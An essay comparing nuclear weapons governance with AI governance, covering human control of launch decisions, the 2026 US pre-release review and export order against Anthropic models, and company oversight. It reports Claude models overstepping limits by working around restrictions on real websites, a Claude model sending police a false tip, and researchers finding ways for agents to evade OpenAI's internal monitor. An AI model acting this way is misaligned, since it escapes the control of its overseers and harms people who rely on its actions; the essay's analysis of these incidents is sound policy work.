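Governments may still keep people in charge of the most serious decisions. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that AI must never replace human judgement in launching nuclear weapons. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, takes this as a sign of growing international consensus. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that voters would punish a leader who proposed letting AI decide on a launch, and that dictators are even less willing to share that power.

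The Modern War Institute gives counterexamples. North Korea said in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone. Promises about the launch decision also don't cover the work that comes before it. If AI sorts the warning data and suggests targets, a president may formally make the decision but have little reason to doubt what the screen shows.

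One response would be to build AI that can refuse orders. Patel accepts that this is difficult because "one person's virtue is another person's misalignment". He likes Dario Amodei's idea that companies should give their models different principles and let customers choose. But an army would presumably choose the most obedient model, so this would help little in the cases that worry him most.

Refusal by AI would also differ from refusal by people because a thousand copies of one model will probably all make the same judgement, right or wrong. The three officers on B-59 were different men and could disagree. Obedience also sometimes helps. By one account of the orders, B-59's captain did not have permission to fire when he wanted to, so an obedient machine in his place would have waited.

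### Systems that do what nobody ordered

Sandia's engineers had to protect bombs from fire, lightning, crashes and careless or disloyal people, but they never had to worry that a bomb would try to bypass its own safety switch. The Modern War Institute essay describes nuclear security as ultimately a matter of controlling people, while AI safety also means controlling a system that might outwit its makers. Researchers call this the alignment problem, the challenge of making sure that an AI system pursues the aims its developers intend.

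In October 2026 Anthropic reported cases in which its Claude models, during tests and internal use, had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal, but it cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Such behaviour makes the best part of the nuclear safety record less relevant to AI. A strong link works because a short circuit cannot adapt to get past it. A safeguard for AI has to work against a system that can try one approach after another and may be more capable next year. Engineers can still make AI safer, but they cannot test a design against a fixed list of hazards and then trust it for thirty years.

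A ministry that took over Claude would inherit the same behaviour and need many of the same engineers to correct it. The ministry might do better than the company if it gave them more time, as defenders of state control hope, or worse if it was racing a foreign rival.

### The heads of AI companies

The American president alone can order a nuclear attack, and critics object to leaving such a decision to one person. Gibbons thinks the same worry applies to people such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, because each can decide to release a model that other people might then use to develop biological weapons, attack power grids or manipulate markets. Gibbons considers this one of the places where the nuclear comparison is useful.

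A chief executive's power to release an AI model is only loosely like a president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. A chief executive answers to a board, investors and the courts, and can withdraw a model that runs on the company's own computers, whereas nobody can recall a launched missile. But the heads of AI companies also have a weaker justification for deciding alone. The usual argument for the president's sole authority is that enemy missiles could arrive within half an hour. AI companies don't have to release models that quickly, so they could easily wait for a second person or an outside body to agree.

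Nationalisation could make this problem worse. Several company heads now make decisions about their own models. If the government owned the companies and Congress added no new checks, one president could make all those decisions.

### What the American government did in 2026

In the summer of 2026 the Trump administration gained some of that power without buying or seizing anything. It had come into office opposed to AI safety rules, but in May, Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported that officials were considering government review of new models before release, an idea they had once mocked. They had changed their minds because of Mythos, an Anthropic model that was very good at exploiting software flaws.

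President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, it instructed national security agencies to build a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and then design a voluntary framework for reviewing unreleased models. One clause ruled out using the order to create a mandatory licence. Just Security argues that the President could not lawfully have created one anyway without a statute authorising it. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that the order still provided for a benchmark that a mandatory system would need.

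Ten days later the Commerce Department turned to export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. On 12 June, it ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, so the company shut down both models for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

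According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that someone had shown officials a way around Fable's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said other public models could find the same flaws. This is Anthropic's account, and the government has not published its evidence. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review.

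OpenAI had meanwhile released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request and after telling officials who they were. In July the administration let it release the model widely. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to a licence, because every company has now seen what happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached the same conclusion in June.

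A government may have good reason to block a dangerous model. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and Anthropic wants officials to be able to stop unsafe releases. Both object to how the administration acted. Anthropic wants a transparent and fair process, based on technical facts, that Congress has set out in law. The Center also imagines a president giving one party's campaign early access to a new model before an election, and critics in Platformer fear that officials will block models they consider "woke". These fears are reasonable when the system has so few rules, but neither source reports that either has happened.

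The administration finished its voluntary framework around 1 August and has not published it. Outsiders don't know which models it covers or which companies have seen it, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued on 1 September to obtain the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. The group also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was relying on.

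The government replied on 30 October that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would not release any part of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) lists among them a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Officials withheld it under exemptions for classified information, information protected by other laws, and privileged internal documents. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that they refused despite a September agreement with the group.

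Some of this secrecy is easy to defend, because if the government published its hacking test, developers could train their models to pass it and attackers might learn from it. But it is hard to see how an enemy would benefit from knowing which law lets the government delay a product. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 imposed much harsher secrecy, but Congress debated it openly and anyone could read it. Nobody has shown that the AI records hide misconduct like the plutonium injections. But as with nuclear files, outsiders cannot tell which records are kept secret for good reason and which merely for convenience.

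The dispute over Fable and Mythos also went better than most nuclear disputes in one way. Anthropic published its objections the same evening, and the controls lasted 18 days. The department might have lifted them as quickly without any publicity. But if Anthropic had been a government laboratory, its managers probably couldn't have publicly called the order a mistake, and the public might not have heard of the order at all.

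### What the companies did

The companies' own control of AI has also been imperfect. In October 2026 METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reported on OpenAI's system for monitoring AI agents inside the company. Two outside researchers had tested the system for three weeks and found several ways for an agent to avoid detection. When they started, OpenAI was not monitoring its models during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. The company now monitors that stage for its most capable models.

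OpenAI's and Anthropic's handling of safety problems compares well with the government's nuclear record. OpenAI gave critics deep access to its systems and fixed a large gap within months. By contrast, the Department of Energy kept inspectors out of Rocky Flats for years, and the Pentagon took until 1990 to deal with bombs that engineers had warned about in 1974. Anthropic also reported its own models' misbehaviour, although one American police force complained that the company had taken two months to detect and report a false tip sent by Claude.

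Historians know about the government's nuclear failures because they have read decades of private memos, and nobody outside the AI companies can read theirs. The Atomic Energy Commission would look much better if its own announcements were the only evidence. Customers could not have pushed OpenAI to fix its monitoring because they never saw the agents it was supposed to cover.

At an event about AI agents that had escaped their developers' controls, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a research institute, said voluntary reports from companies had proved insufficient. Arnold wants to require companies to report incidents, give investigators the power to look into serious ones, and let outsiders see more of how companies use AI internally. The history of Rocky Flats is a good reason to apply the same rules to government laboratories.
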